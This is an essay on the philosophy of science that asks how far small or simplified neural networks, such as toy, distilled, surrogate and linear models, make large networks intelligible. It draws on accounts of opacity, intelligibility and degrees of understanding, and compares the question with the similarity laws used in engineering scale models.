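# Degrees of Intelligibility: What Scaled-Down Neural Networks Show About Full-Scale Ones

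## Large networks, simplified versions and the meaning of intelligibility

An artificial neural network is a computer model that learns a task from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. Scientists use such networks to predict how proteins fold, replace parts of climate models and model the brain, among other things (Buijsman and Durán, 2024, *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*). Many of the networks that predict well are very large, and large networks are hard to understand. Researchers therefore often study something smaller or simpler, such as a tiny network that they can take apart completely, or a handful of rules that imitate a big network's answers. How much this teaches them about the big network is in dispute, and the answer depends partly on what it means to understand a network.

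### How a neural network works

The basic part is the artificial neuron, which is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed rule that usually puts a bend in the relation between input and output. One common rule replaces every negative sum with zero. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, constant b and activation function f gives out

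f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. For example, a network might have two inputs, two neurons in the middle and one at the end. One middle neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and the other computes x₂ − x₁, and both replace negative results with zero. The end neuron adds their outputs. If the inputs are 7 and 4, the middle neurons output 3 and 0, and the end neuron outputs 3. The constants are all zero, so the six weights (1, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1) determine the network's output for any pair of inputs.

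Nobody picks the weights of a working network by hand. Its builders start with random weights and adjust them by gradient descent. This procedure needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers on a set of training examples. For each weight w, a computer works out how the loss L would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

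w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of each step. The computer repeats these steps until the loss is barely falling. Buijsman and Durán say a typical network has millions of weights and the largest have trillions, too many for anyone to follow the adjustments directly.

The builders of a trained network have every weight and every operation, yet a researcher who reads through the weights will not find out how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students in an ordinary course come to understand those lines. But they wrote that nobody could say much about the trained network beyond pointing to its weights and elementary operations. This is partly because a single weight has no meaning by itself. The effect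 of a weight of 0.37, for example, depends on all the weights around it. A symbol in a physics-based model may stand for temperature or pressure, whereas a neural network, as Buijsman and Durán note, contains no explicit representation of physical quantities.

Understanding a network takes more than a complete and correct list of its weights. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) sets a modest standard, which is a description of how the network works that is more compressed than the full list of weights and activity values. The essay concedes that nobody can guarantee a satisfying description of this kind for every trained network.

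### Opacity

Philosophers call this difficulty opacity. The usual definition comes from Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly all the steps and parts that matter for judging its results. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person, so the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another, and it can become clear to someone over time. What counts as relevant also varies. Humphreys mentions a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs as part of the justification and another finds too trivial to keep.

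Humphreys also defines a stronger condition. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant elements. He had computer simulations in mind and thought most of them are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce.

Large neural networks look like a similar case. A person who did one multiplication a second would need about 32,000 years to go once through a trillion weights, compared with a few seconds for the six-weight network. But the length of the calculation cannot be the whole problem. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, with no obvious way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Somebody who did spend the 32,000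 years would be in much the same position. It also seems possible for a network to be far too long to trace by hand without being essentially opaque. If a short description captured everything that matters for judging the network's outputs, the individual multiplications would no longer be the relevant elements. Whether large networks have such descriptions is an empirical question that Humphreys' definition leaves open.

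### Understanding of a model and understanding with a model

An engineer may want to know how a network itself works, while a climate scientist may care about it only as a means of learning about the climate. Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020), in *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, distinguish understanding *of* a model, which the engineer wants, from understanding *with* a model, which means using the model to understand something in the world.

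On their view, scientists can use a model to understand its subject only if they have some understanding of the model and it represents the subject adequately. Suppose that a network's rainfall forecast jumps when one input changes slightly. A scientist who has not experimented with the network might take the jump for a fact about rain, when experiments could have shown that it is a quirk of the network. Emily Sullivan (2022), a philosopher of science, disagrees about how much understanding of the model scientists need.

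A scaled-down network is a slightly more complicated case, because it helps people to understand something that is itself a model. A researcher who studies a small network to learn about a large one seeks understanding *with* the small network and *of* the large one. Both of Jebeile and colleagues' conditions then apply to the small network. She has to grasp it, and it has to resemble the large one in the respects that matter. It is quite possible to meet the first condition but not the second.

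### Anticipating results without calculating them

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test in 2005 for whether a person understands a model, though they framed it for scientific theories. A theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". The kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as many moving particles, passes easily. One can see without solving an equation that halving a gas's volume with a piston must raise its pressure, because the particles will strike the walls more often. De Regt (2019), in *From Explanation to Understanding*, attributes the theory's intelligibility to physicists' ability to picture it and follow the causes it describes.

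The test also applies fairly easily to neural networks. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had proposed almost the same test for them, following a guideline of the physicist Richard Feynman, which was whether we can say something about how a network behaves without simulating it in detail. A network is then intelligible to a person to the extent that they can use it to reason about its behaviour, for instance by anticipating results without running it.

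The words "a given person" matter because the same network can be intelligible to one person and not to another. Someone who remembers school algebra will soon notice that the six-weight network always outputs the distance between its two inputs. She can predict that swapping the inputs, or adding ten to both, won't change the output. A child who can add and multiply but has never met algebra has the same information and can work out the correct output for any pair of numbers, but will have no idea what the next output will be until he calculates it. Circumstances matter too. If the same six weights were scattered among ten thousand others in an unlabelled file, algebra would not help the first person much.

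De Regt treats intelligibility as a value that depends on scientists' skills and background knowledge, not as an intrinsic property of a theory. It is still not a matter of taste, because others can check whether a person can anticipate a theory's consequences. He regards this ability as sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, so a theory could be intelligible in some other way. That qualification is useful for large computer models. Jebeile and colleagues doubt that anyone can foresee the behaviour of a complex climate model unaided. Scientists instead vary its settings, run it again and get a feel for what it will do. This familiarity grows with practice, which suggests that intelligibility might come in degrees.

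A theory can pass the test and still be false. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the escape of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. The theory accounted for why a candle goes out in a closed vessel (the air fills with phlogiston and can absorb no more), and de Regt argues that it was intelligible to the chemists of the time, who were trained to think more about qualities than about weights and measures. De Regt's full account of understanding also requires explanations to fit the evidence and be consistent, but a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story might meet all of these requirements and still give no understanding. The same worry applies to simplified accounts of neural networks, which can be easy to reason with, match the network in every case that anyone has checked, and still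 be wrong about how the network gets its answers.

### Five ways to scale a network down

In this report, a full-scale network is one that people use for a task. A scaled-down version is any simpler model that researchers study to understand the full-scale network. They make these versions in several quite different ways.

The most direct way to simplify a large network is to keep its architecture, the layout of layers and connections, and train it at a smaller size. A developer with a language model of a hundred layers might train one with four layers on the same sort of text. The small model does the same job less well. The developer wants to know whether its parts divide the work in the same way as the large model's parts.

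A toy network is a very small network trained on an artificial task whose correct solution is known in advance. A standard task is modular arithmetic, which works like a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. In AI, "toy" can refer either to the network or to the data, as kindxiaoming notes in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* *The pea the mouse and the LLM*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, likens toy networks to laboratory mice because the networks are small enough for controlled intervention and simple enough that researchers can sometimes trace the whole computation. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recommends toy networks for trying out methods of analysis. With a large network nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can tell whether a method has found it. According to the essay, it is hard to see why a method that fails on a toy network would work on a large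 one. Success on a toy network is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on a large one than failure is. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* cautions that researchers who know the correct answer beforehand may credit the method with a discovery that their own knowledge guided them to.

Mathematicians simplify a network by changing its equations until they can solve them. The classic case is the linear network, which has no activation functions. Three layers of weights W₁, W₂ and W₃ then do nothing but multiply the input x in turn:

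y = W₃W₂W₁x

The three tables of weights multiply into a single table, so the trained network can compute only what one layer can. This simplification lets theorists derive how the network behaves, and sometimes how it changes during training, without simulating it. Humphreys argued that where an exact solution replaces a simulation, the opacity between a model and its application disappears. But because the mathematician removed the bend in the activation function, the network is linear and cannot compute the distance between two numbers. It would have to give 1 for the inputs 1 and 0, and 1 for the inputs 0 and 1, so by linearity it would give 2 for the inputs 1 and 1, whose distance is 0.

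A distilled network is a small network trained to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Suppose a large image classifier assigns a photograph a 90 per cent chance of showing a cat, 9 per cent a lynx and 1 per cent a lorry. The engineer trains the small network to match these three probabilities, whereas ordinary training would supply only the correct label, "cat". If this succeeds, the two networks give the same answers, though they may compute them differently.

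A surrogate model is a simple model of another type, fitted to the full-scale network's outputs. For a network that estimates which hospital patients will return within a month, the surrogate could be a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the patient is over 70 and whether she has been admitted twice this year. A nurse could apply the tree from memory. She would then understand the tree, but its value as a guide to the network depends on its fidelity, or how closely it matches the network. Fidelity can concern outputs or internal workings, and a tree can agree with the network on 95 patients in 100 without matching its internal workings at all.

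### The apparent trade-off

All five kinds of version seem to involve the same trade-off. Sullivan describes Deep Patient, a model that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from medical records more accurately than its competitors but is more opaque. Scaling down has the opposite effect. People can follow the smaller or simpler model, but it may lack what makes the large one work. According to the LessWrong post, people immediately object that some phenomena appear only at scale, so a mechanism that matters in a large system may never appear in a small one.

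Other sciences have long accepted the same trade-off. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* cites the Ising model in physics and the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, which scientists find useful for grasping concepts and possibilities even though neither maps accurately onto its target. A physicist can usually say what the Ising model leaves out of a real magnet, but researchers may not know what a small neural network leaves out of a large one, since that is part of what they hoped to learn from the small one.

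Larger networks may not always be harder to understand. A network made of a thousand copies of the six-weight network would have 6,000 weights, but anyone who understood one copy would understand them all. The same person could fail to understand a fifty-weight network with no such pattern. If large trained networks contain a good deal of repetition or other structure, the trade-off between size and intelligibility may be milder than it looks, and we may be able to learn from small networks what structure to look for. If large networks lack such structure, a small network could be perfectly clear but almost irrelevant to understanding them.

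Which of these is closer to the truth depends on several questions that a definition cannot settle. One is whether people predict the behaviour of simpler models better when tested, or only feel that they understand them better. Another is how much a small network and a large one must share for an explanation of the small one to apply to the large one, and whether mechanisms found at one size recur at another. The matter is more pressing for a scientist whose network already predicts well, because she must decide how much of it she has to understand before drawing conclusions from it about the brain or the climate.

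## Can a model be more or less intelligible? Definitions and tests with people

Checking whether a scaled-down network is easier to understand than the full-scale one requires a way to measure intelligibility. Philosophers have proposed several, but most of them had scientific theories or things like the climate in mind, so some measures fit neural networks better than others.

### Counting what-if questions

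In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding* (2015), the philosophers Kuorikoski and Ylikoski proposed that to understand something is to be able to say correctly what would have happened if things had been different, what will happen if someone changes them, and how to bring about a desired change. On their account, the more of these what-if questions a person can answer correctly, and the more precise her answers, the more she understands, while wrong answers don't count however confident she is.

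The six-weight network that outputs the distance between two numbers can illustrate such questions. With inputs 7 and 4 it outputs 3. A person could be asked what it would output if the first input were 9 instead. Someone who answers "5" understands a little more than someone who answers "something larger". A person could also be asked what would happen if an engineer set the last weight to zero. The end neuron would then ignore the middle neuron that computes x₂ − x₁, so the network would still output 3 for the inputs 7 and 4, but 0 for the inputs 4 and 7. Someone could easily answer the question about the input correctly and have no idea how to answer the one about the weight.

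Kuorikoski and Ylikoski add that an explanation always concerns a contrast. Tufted ears may explain why a classifier labels a photograph "lynx" rather than "cat", but they probably have little to do with why the label isn't "lorry". A person may therefore understand one contrast well and another not at all, even for the same photograph and label.

Counting the questions a person can answer about a network is complicated by memorisation and by some questions mattering more than others. The six-weight network accepts any pair of numbers, so there are infinitely many questions about what it outputs, and anyone who has noticed that it computes a distance can answer all of them. A child who has memorised the outputs for fifty pairs would get the same mark if an examiner happened to ask only about those pairs. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would not count this as understanding, which they take to be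 an ability to use knowledge rather than just memorise true statements. An examiner can deal with memorising by asking about new cases. But Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also think that some questions are worth more because they matter more for theory or practice, so somebody has to decide which ones those are before counting.

It is also unclear whether the one answering is the person alone or the person with their tools. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski discuss Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counters sit on a checkerboard and a counter moves to a random empty square whenever too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even if counters move only when fewer than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind, the board ends up highly segregated. Few people could work that out in their heads, but they can with a board or a computer. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski therefore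 treat the modeller and the board together as the one who understands.

A person with a computer can answer any question about a neural network's outputs by running the network, so on this measure the two together would get full marks on a network with six weights and on one with six billion. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski distinguish using a simulation from understanding it. They say that someone who merely uses a simulation cannot infer what would happen if its parts were changed, or tell where it stops being applicable. But the person with the computer could change the parts too, and run the network again. To separate intelligible networks from opaque ones, the examiner has to forbid running the network during the test. People could still run it beforehand, which for a large model may be the main way to prepare for the test.

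The philosopher Gabriel Siegel accepts that X explains Y when intervening on X changes Y in a predictable way, but objects to another part of the account, the idea that explaining something by providing a model also means understanding it. A network can certainly be explained without being understood. A researcher could publish a correct explanation in a form that none of her readers can use, and they would do no better on the exam than before.

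Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think that explanations can be good in several partly independent ways. A good one still holds when background conditions change, separates fine-grained alternatives, gets the facts right, fits with other knowledge and is easy to use. Improving an explanation in one respect often makes it worse in another. The checkerboard model produces segregation under many different assumptions, but it only lets a sociologist conclude that some factor affects the speed of segregation, not by how much. If she added every street and landlord, the model would represent the city more accurately, but she might be able to answer fewer questions with it because it would be too complicated to handle. This is probably the best general reason for scaling a network down, though it applies only if the omitted detail doesn't matter for the question.

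### Distance from an ideal

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding phenomena*, measures understanding by how close it comes to an ideal, rather than by counting up from zero. The ideal is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of a phenomenon, and people understand the phenomenon to the degree that their knowledge approximates this. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, reports that Khalifa uses a different ideal, which is knowledge of whatever science takes to be the best explanation of the phenomenon.

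Kelp's requirement that knowledge be well connected helps explain why a complete list of a network's weights is not enough to understand the network. The list is comprehensive, but someone who has it presumably lacks the connections that would let her get from one fact to another.

It is harder to measure anyone's distance from the ideal. With a toy network, researchers know the correct solution to the task and may know the full computation, so they can say roughly how far a student still has to go. Nobody has Kelp's ideal knowledge of a large language model or Khalifa's best explanation of one, so nobody can say how close a given researcher has come. Baumberger raises the further difficulty that people may be able to understand some things that have no explanation. If so, maximal understanding of those things can't consist in knowing the best explanation.

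*Beyond explanation* (2020) makes a person's degree of understanding proportional to the comprehensiveness and accuracy of her model of what depends on what, without appealing to an ideal. This definition requires combining two quantities. Suppose one student's picture of a ten-layer network covers every layer and is half right, while another's covers five layers and is entirely right. Multiplying coverage by accuracy would give a tie, but it isn't obvious why we should multiply them.

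Baumberger thinks that most philosophers agree that understanding comes in degrees and then forget about it. Many of them look for the conditions under which a person simply understands something, and add the degrees afterwards. He argues that this leads to a dilemma. If the conditions leave out some of the ways in which understanding can improve, it becomes unclear why a better state is better *understanding* and not understanding plus something else. If they include all of them, and everyone has to meet them all, hardly anyone understands anything. His own proposal puts the degrees into the definition. A person understands a subject by means of a theory only if she accepts the theory firmly enough to use it, and she understands the subject to the degree that

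1. she grasps the theory, in the sense of being able to make use of it,
2. the theory answers to the facts, and
3. she has good reasons for accepting it.

Baumberger counts models as theories for this purpose, so the definition applies naturally to someone who uses a scaled-down version of a network to understand the full-scale one. Her grasp is her ability to reason with the scaled-down version. That version answers to the facts to the extent that it is faithful to the full-scale network, and her reasons are the evidence that it is faithful. The nurse with the short decision tree grasps it very well, but she has little reason to accept it if nobody has compared it with the hospital's network on patients like hers.

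Philosophers disagree about whether how well someone understands a subject depends partly on the accuracy of her theory. In the sixteenth century, Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the earth at the centre, had a theory that was easy for them to use and predicted well. Copernican astronomers correctly put the sun at the centre, but their theory was less intelligible to astronomers of the time and predicted less. If degrees of understanding depend only on the ability to use a theory, the Ptolemaic astronomers understood the planets better. Baumberger reports that Wilkenfeld finds this absurd, while de Regt and Gijsbers accept it. Baumberger replies that the fair comparison is between two astronomers whose theories are equally easy to use and predict equally well, and that the Copernican then clearly understands more. He seems to be right about that case, but it leaves open how much accuracy a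 person should give up for a theory she can use.

He doesn't offer a formula for this. He suggests that in a classroom, it matters more that students can work with a climate model than that it closely resembles the climate. For someone who needs reliable projections for one region, a closer resemblance is worth having even if it makes the model somewhat harder to use. Presumably the same is true of networks, so a scaled-down version that is good for teaching could be a poor basis for deciding whether to trust the full-scale network with patients.

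### Levels, people and purposes

A network can also be clear in one respect and obscure in another. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, reports Zerilli's distinction between tractability, intelligibility and fathomability. A model is tractable if a computer can run it, which is true of every working network. It is intelligible if a person could in principle work out what its parts and their relations mean, and this comes in degrees. It is fathomable to the extent that a person can see straight away how it gets from inputs to outputs. A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, can be intelligible but unfathomable. A patient reader could decipher every question in every tree, but with five hundred trees she would not take in the logic of the whole. Being able to anticipate a model's results without running it is closer to what Zerilli calls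 fathomability.

Creel, whom Duede also discusses, distinguishes three levels of transparency in computational models. Algorithmic transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs, structural transparency is knowledge of how the model's parts carry out those rules, and runtime transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually runs. Duede argues that deep networks lack both algorithmic and structural transparency, because the algorithm develops during training and nobody knows which algorithm the weights carry out.

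Zerilli's three terms seem to match Creel's levels only loosely, though Duede says they mirror them. Fathomability concerns how readily a person takes a model in, whereas Creel's levels concern what there is to know about it. A researcher might discover a network's algorithm after months of work, and the network would then be algorithmically transparent to her even though it was never easy to fathom. Creel's levels are still useful for scaled-down versions, because a version can help at one level and not at another. For example, a surrogate tree might give a doctor rules that reproduce most of a network's answers. The doctor would learn nothing from the tree about the network's weights, and would not learn its algorithm unless the network actually follows those rules.

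Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, distinguish kinds of intelligibility by what people need. A woman identified by a face recognition system wants to know what would have changed the result, such as the lighting or her glasses. The system's operator needs to know what it is for and in which conditions it works. An engineer trying to improve it needs to know about its internal processes. Having one of these kinds of knowledge doesn't guarantee having the others. Zhou and Danks point out that someone can know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing which of infinitely many procedures it uses. It might square both numbers and subtract, or multiply their sum by their difference.

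Zhou and Danks use the point against a simple argument that intelligibility must reduce accuracy. The intelligible models are a subset of all the models an engineer could build, so the most accurate model overall is at least as accurate as the most accurate intelligible one. Requiring an intelligible model can therefore never raise the best available accuracy, and will usually lower it if the subset is small. The mathematics is correct, but the argument depends on a fixed line between intelligible models and the rest. Zhou and Danks deny that intelligibility is a property of a model in isolation, so which models count as intelligible would depend on the person and her goals. If intelligibility also comes in degrees, an engineer could ask how much accuracy she loses with each small increase in it, and the loss might be very small at first.

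The modeller's aim also matters. Around 1950 Phillips built MONIAC, a machine that modelled a national economy with tubes and valves. Its parts stood for parts of the economy, so someone who could follow the machine could follow the model. A computer model of an economy need not have this correspondence, and a reader might follow every operation in it without learning anything about money. Similarly, a person can understand Monte Carlo methods, which approximate an answer by drawing random numbers, and know nothing about bombs, even though scientists have used these methods to model the ignition of a nuclear bomb as well as to do statistical inference.

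Something similar applies to neural networks. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its errors. Researchers who use this theory build networks intended to match the computations in the cortex. An engineer who trains a deep network to label photographs usually has no such aim. It makes sense to ask what a step in the predictive-processing network stands for in the brain, but the same question about the engineer's network may have no answer, and she may not need one. One could conclude that a network's transparency depends mainly on the purpose of the modelling and less on how complicated the computations are.

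That seems too strong. The purpose determines what a person needs to know about a network, but it can't make those things easy to find out. A neuroscientist may intend each layer of her billion-weight network to stand for a stage of processing in the cortex and still be unable to say how the trained network recognises a face. She may also be wrong that the layers correspond to those stages.

### Three networks and fifty questions

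The results of an intelligibility test depend heavily on what the examiner asks. Suppose a student spends a week with each of three networks and then answers 50 what-if questions about each, without running the network. Thirty of the questions are about outputs, such as what the network will output if the photograph is darker. The other twenty are about inner steps, such as what will change if someone deletes a particular neuron.

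| Network | Outputs (of 30) | Inner steps (of 20) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| B | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| C | 15 | 5 | 20 |

A and B have the same total, but only because of the mix of questions. The student answered 90 per cent of the output questions about A and 30 per cent of those about inner steps. For B the figures are 60 and 75 per cent. If questions about outputs make up a share w of the marks, her results are

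A: 0.90w + 0.30(1 − w)

B: 0.60w + 0.75(1 − w)

These are equal only if w is 0.6, the share in this exam. A scores higher if the share for outputs is larger, and B scores higher if it is smaller. The student did worse on network C than on A or B in both kinds of question, so C is the least intelligible of the three for her, whatever the shares.

Mathematicians call this a partial ordering, which means that only some pairs can be ranked. One of Baumberger's reviewers pointed out that his definition also gives only a partial ordering. If one person grasps her theory better but another has a theory that is closer to the facts, the definition alone does not determine who understands more. Baumberger answers that people can often judge intuitively in a particular context. Some of these judgements can be used to set the weights of the two factors and others to test them, just as scientists calibrate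 a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. This would help if people's judgements about A and B agreed, but an engineer and a doctor could well judge differently.

People also say that someone simply understands a network, with no mention of degrees. This is compatible with the table, since an exam with graded marks can have a pass mark. A doctor who has to notice when a network's output looks odd might need 24 out of 30 on outputs, and by that standard the student understands A but not B. An engineer who has to repair the network might need 14 out of 20 on inner steps, and by that standard the student understands B but not A. Kelp also ties the pass mark to a task, holding that a person can truly be said to understand something if she knows enough about it to perform the task that the context sets. De Regt and Dieks's test, recognising a theory's consequences without exact calculation,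 could be one such pass mark.

### The feeling of understanding

People are bad at judging how well they understand something, so we can't rely on asking the student how well she understands each network, though that would be much less trouble. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, distinguishes understanding, which is an ability, from the feeling of having grasped something. The feeling helps people decide when they know enough to stop looking for information, but it is often mistaken. It also tends to come all at once ("Now I've got it!"), while understanding comes in degrees.

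Ylikoski relies on a series of experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues. The researchers taught participants to rate how well they understood something on a seven-point scale, then asked them to rate their understanding of many devices and systems. Next, participants explained in detail how some of these worked, and after each explanation they rated their original knowledge again. They rated it again after answering questions that experts consider central to understanding the device, and a final time after reading a short expert explanation.

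Across several studies the ratings dropped sharply from one round to the next, and many participants were shocked by how little they knew. The effect occurred mainly with explanations. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories fairly well, so a general tendency to boast probably doesn't explain the drop. These are still self-ratings, and participants who have just struggled to explain a device may underrate their understanding. But the experiments are good evidence against relying on people's first impressions of how well they understand something.

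Keil suggests four causes, all of which could easily affect people who study networks. First, people may confuse what they know with what they can read off the thing in front of them. A nurse with a decision tree printed on a card can answer any question about the tree by looking at it, and she may credit herself with knowledge that is really on the card. Second, people may mistake knowing what a part does for knowing how it does it. Most drivers know that the brakes slow the car but couldn't say much about the brake lines, and a researcher who has labelled a group of neurons "edge detector" may be in a similar position. Third, explanations have no obvious end, so people cannot easily check whether they have reached it, though a researcher with a toy network can at least compare her explanation with the known solution. Fourth, people seldom have to give explanations, so they get little practice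 in noticing when their explanations fail.

Ylikoski thinks that scientists also suffer from the illusion, since they have the same minds as other people. Journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for explanations, and a scientist at the frontier of her field cannot look up an expert's answer, as Keil's participants could. He presents this as a hypothesis, and Keil's participants were ordinary people, so training might help more than he expects.

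Kuorikoski and Ylikoski warn that people can mistake skill in handling a model for understanding of the thing it models, and that models that are very easy to play with can make this worse. A researcher who has spent a year on a toy network may be able to answer every question about it. She could then come to feel that she understands large language models too, even though nobody has tested her understanding of them.

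### Testing whether a scaled-down version helps

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski suggest comparing which what-if questions scientists can answer correctly with and without a model, and checking whether the model also gives them false beliefs about their own abilities. A fairly simple experiment could do this for neural networks. Experimenters randomly divide volunteers into two groups, and both study examples of a full-scale network's inputs and outputs. One group also gets a scaled-down version of the network. Everyone then answers the same questions about the *full-scale* network and says how confident they are in each answer. If the volunteers with the scaled-down version get more answers right, it has helped them. If they are only more confident, it has given them an illusion of understanding.

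Networks are unusually good subjects for such a test because an experimenter can change an input, or set one of the weights to zero, and run the network to see what it does. Nobody can change the preferences of Chicago's residents to see who was right about segregation. The volunteers in the test have to predict the network's response without running it.

If a decision tree agrees with a network on 95 patients in 100, a volunteer who follows the tree will get about 95 per cent of ordinary questions about the network's outputs right. She will have learned something useful, but her mark won't show whether she knows anything about how the network works or when the tree will mispredict its output. The exam therefore needs plenty of cases in which the tree and the network disagree, as well as cases in which the network is wrong. It also needs questions about changes to the network's internals,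 marked separately for the reason that networks A and B illustrate.

Experiments in which people study only simple models can establish less about large networks. If people predicted trees with five questions better than trees with fifty, the result would show something about how much people can take in, which would help anyone designing a surrogate. It would not show that people who had mastered a small tree could predict the network behind it, because that also depends on the tree's fidelity. The experimenters also could not extrapolate from these trees to large networks, since a large network with a repeating structure may be easier to predict than a tree with fifty unrelated questions.

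Results would also depend on the volunteers' skills, so a test on students would be weak evidence of how intelligible the networks are to the engineers who work with them every day.

### A common benchmark

De Regt and his colleagues have started to develop a benchmark for degrees of understanding in both humans and machines, which he discusses in the podcast interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (Brain Inspired, 2025). It would test what a person or system can do, such as answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in other circumstances. De Regt's account of understanding allows for such a benchmark because it requires neither conscious awareness nor a true theory.

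Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also define understanding by what people can do, but they count only correct answers. In practice the two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because whoever marks a benchmark has to decide which answers are right. A false theory lowers someone's score only on questions where it leads to wrong answers. A chemist who believed in phlogiston could have done well on questions about candles in closed vessels, but would have done badly on whether a metal gains weight when it burns.

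De Regt says in the interview that he still hesitates to call a machine's success on the benchmark real understanding. Ylikoski's view leaves less room for hesitation, because he calls understanding a behavioural concept. People judge whether somebody understands something by her performance, not by guessing what is in her mind. It seems to follow that a machine which keeps answering new and varied questions correctly has as good a claim to understanding as a student with the same marks. Anyone who wants to deny this could look for questions that the machine gets wrong and the student gets right. If there are none, they would have to say what understanding involves besides such abilities, and it can't just be the feeling of understanding.

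## When does a simplified model explain the model it simplifies? The philosophical arguments

Shipbuilders tow model hulls through tanks, and aircraft designers test model wings in wind tunnels, to predict how the full-size versions will behave. They can rely on the results because they know the conditions under which the model behaves like the full-size version. Anyone who wants to explain a large neural network by studying a small one also needs to know such conditions, or needs a good substitute.

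### Scale models

A model wing can be a perfect miniature of the real one and still mislead its designer. The physicists Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly give the condition it has to meet in Physics Today's *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (2011). If a fluid keeps a constant temperature and does not compress, it flows in the same way around two bodies of the same shape when they have the same Reynolds number,

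Re = UL/ν

where U is the speed of the flow, L is the length of the body, and ν is the fluid's kinematic viscosity, roughly its reluctance to flow. The forces at every pair of matching points then stand in the same proportion, so an engineer can convert measurements on the model into predictions about the real wing.

For a one-tenth model in the same fluid, L is ten times smaller and ν stays the same, so U must be ten times larger. To learn about a wing at 30 metres a second, the engineer must blow air over the model at 300 metres a second. This is close to the speed of sound, where air compresses and the rule no longer holds. If she tests the model at 30 metres a second instead, its Reynolds number is a tenth of the wing's.

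The article considers a submarine 110 metres long that travels at 20 knots. A six-metre model towed at 10 knots reaches only about 1/36 of the submarine's Reynolds number, which makes it a poor guide to turbulence. To match that number in water, the model would have to travel at about 370 knots. Engineers at NASA got close to the submarine's value by using very cold gas in a wind tunnel instead of water.

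When the numbers do match, results can agree closely even across very different scales. A group at Princeton measured friction in a 34-metre pipe that weighed about 25 tons, and a group in Oregon measured it in a 28-centimetre tube that weighed about an ounce. Where the Reynolds numbers overlapped, the results agreed to within about 2 per cent.

Sterrett, in *Scale Modeling*, warns against thinking of a scale model as a shrunken copy of the original. The modeller has to keep certain ratios constant, which may require different materials. For example, engineers who modelled an ocean cable used PVC piping to get the right stiffness and added powdered lead to get the right density. Sterrett also points out that two systems are similar only with respect to some behaviour. A model that correctly predicts how heat spreads through a building may be useless for predicting what an earthquake would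 do to the building.

Knowing the right dimensionless number does not make it safe to extrapolate far beyond the measurements. A layer of fluid that is hot below and cold above starts to circulate, and the heat it carries grows roughly as a power of another dimensionless number, the Rayleigh number. The Oregon group found a power of 0.31 across eleven orders of magnitude. A group in Grenoble with nearly identical equipment found that the power rose to 0.39 at a Rayleigh number of about 2 × 10¹¹. The gap between the two laws widens as the Rayleigh number increases. Flows inside planets and stars have Rayleigh numbers of 10²⁰ or more, and at 10²⁴ the predicted heat flows differ by a factor of about ten. A third team's results supported the Oregon result, but according to Physics Today there was still no consensus in 2011 about what happens at very high Rayleigh numbers.

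### Whether networks have a similarity law

Neural networks have no known equivalent of the Reynolds number that researchers could use to predict, in general, when a small network will work like a large one. This is a little surprising, because the builders have the exact equations of the network and its training. Physicists obtain the Reynolds number by rewriting the equations of flow without units, which leaves it as the only quantity that can vary. But the equations for training a network contain every training example, and it is hard to see how a few numbers could summarize a million photographs.

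A small network may have no chance to learn something a large one can, even if both have the same ratio of training examples to weights. Suppose the large network has a million weights and ten million examples, and the small one has a thousand weights and ten thousand examples. If one sentence in a hundred thousand is in Welsh, the large network's training data would include about a hundred Welsh sentences, and the small one's would probably include none.

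Some narrower law may exist. Theorists can work out how certain simplified networks behave as they grow, and error rates might follow a regular pattern even when nothing else does. But Sterrett's point about behaviours applies here too, because a rule can correctly predict a large network's error rate from those of small networks without showing whether the large and small networks contain the same circuits.

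### Toy models

Philosophers have thought about inferences without a similarity law mostly in connection with toy models, which are extremely simple and highly idealised models of a phenomenon. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) divide toy models by whether they belong to a well-confirmed theory.

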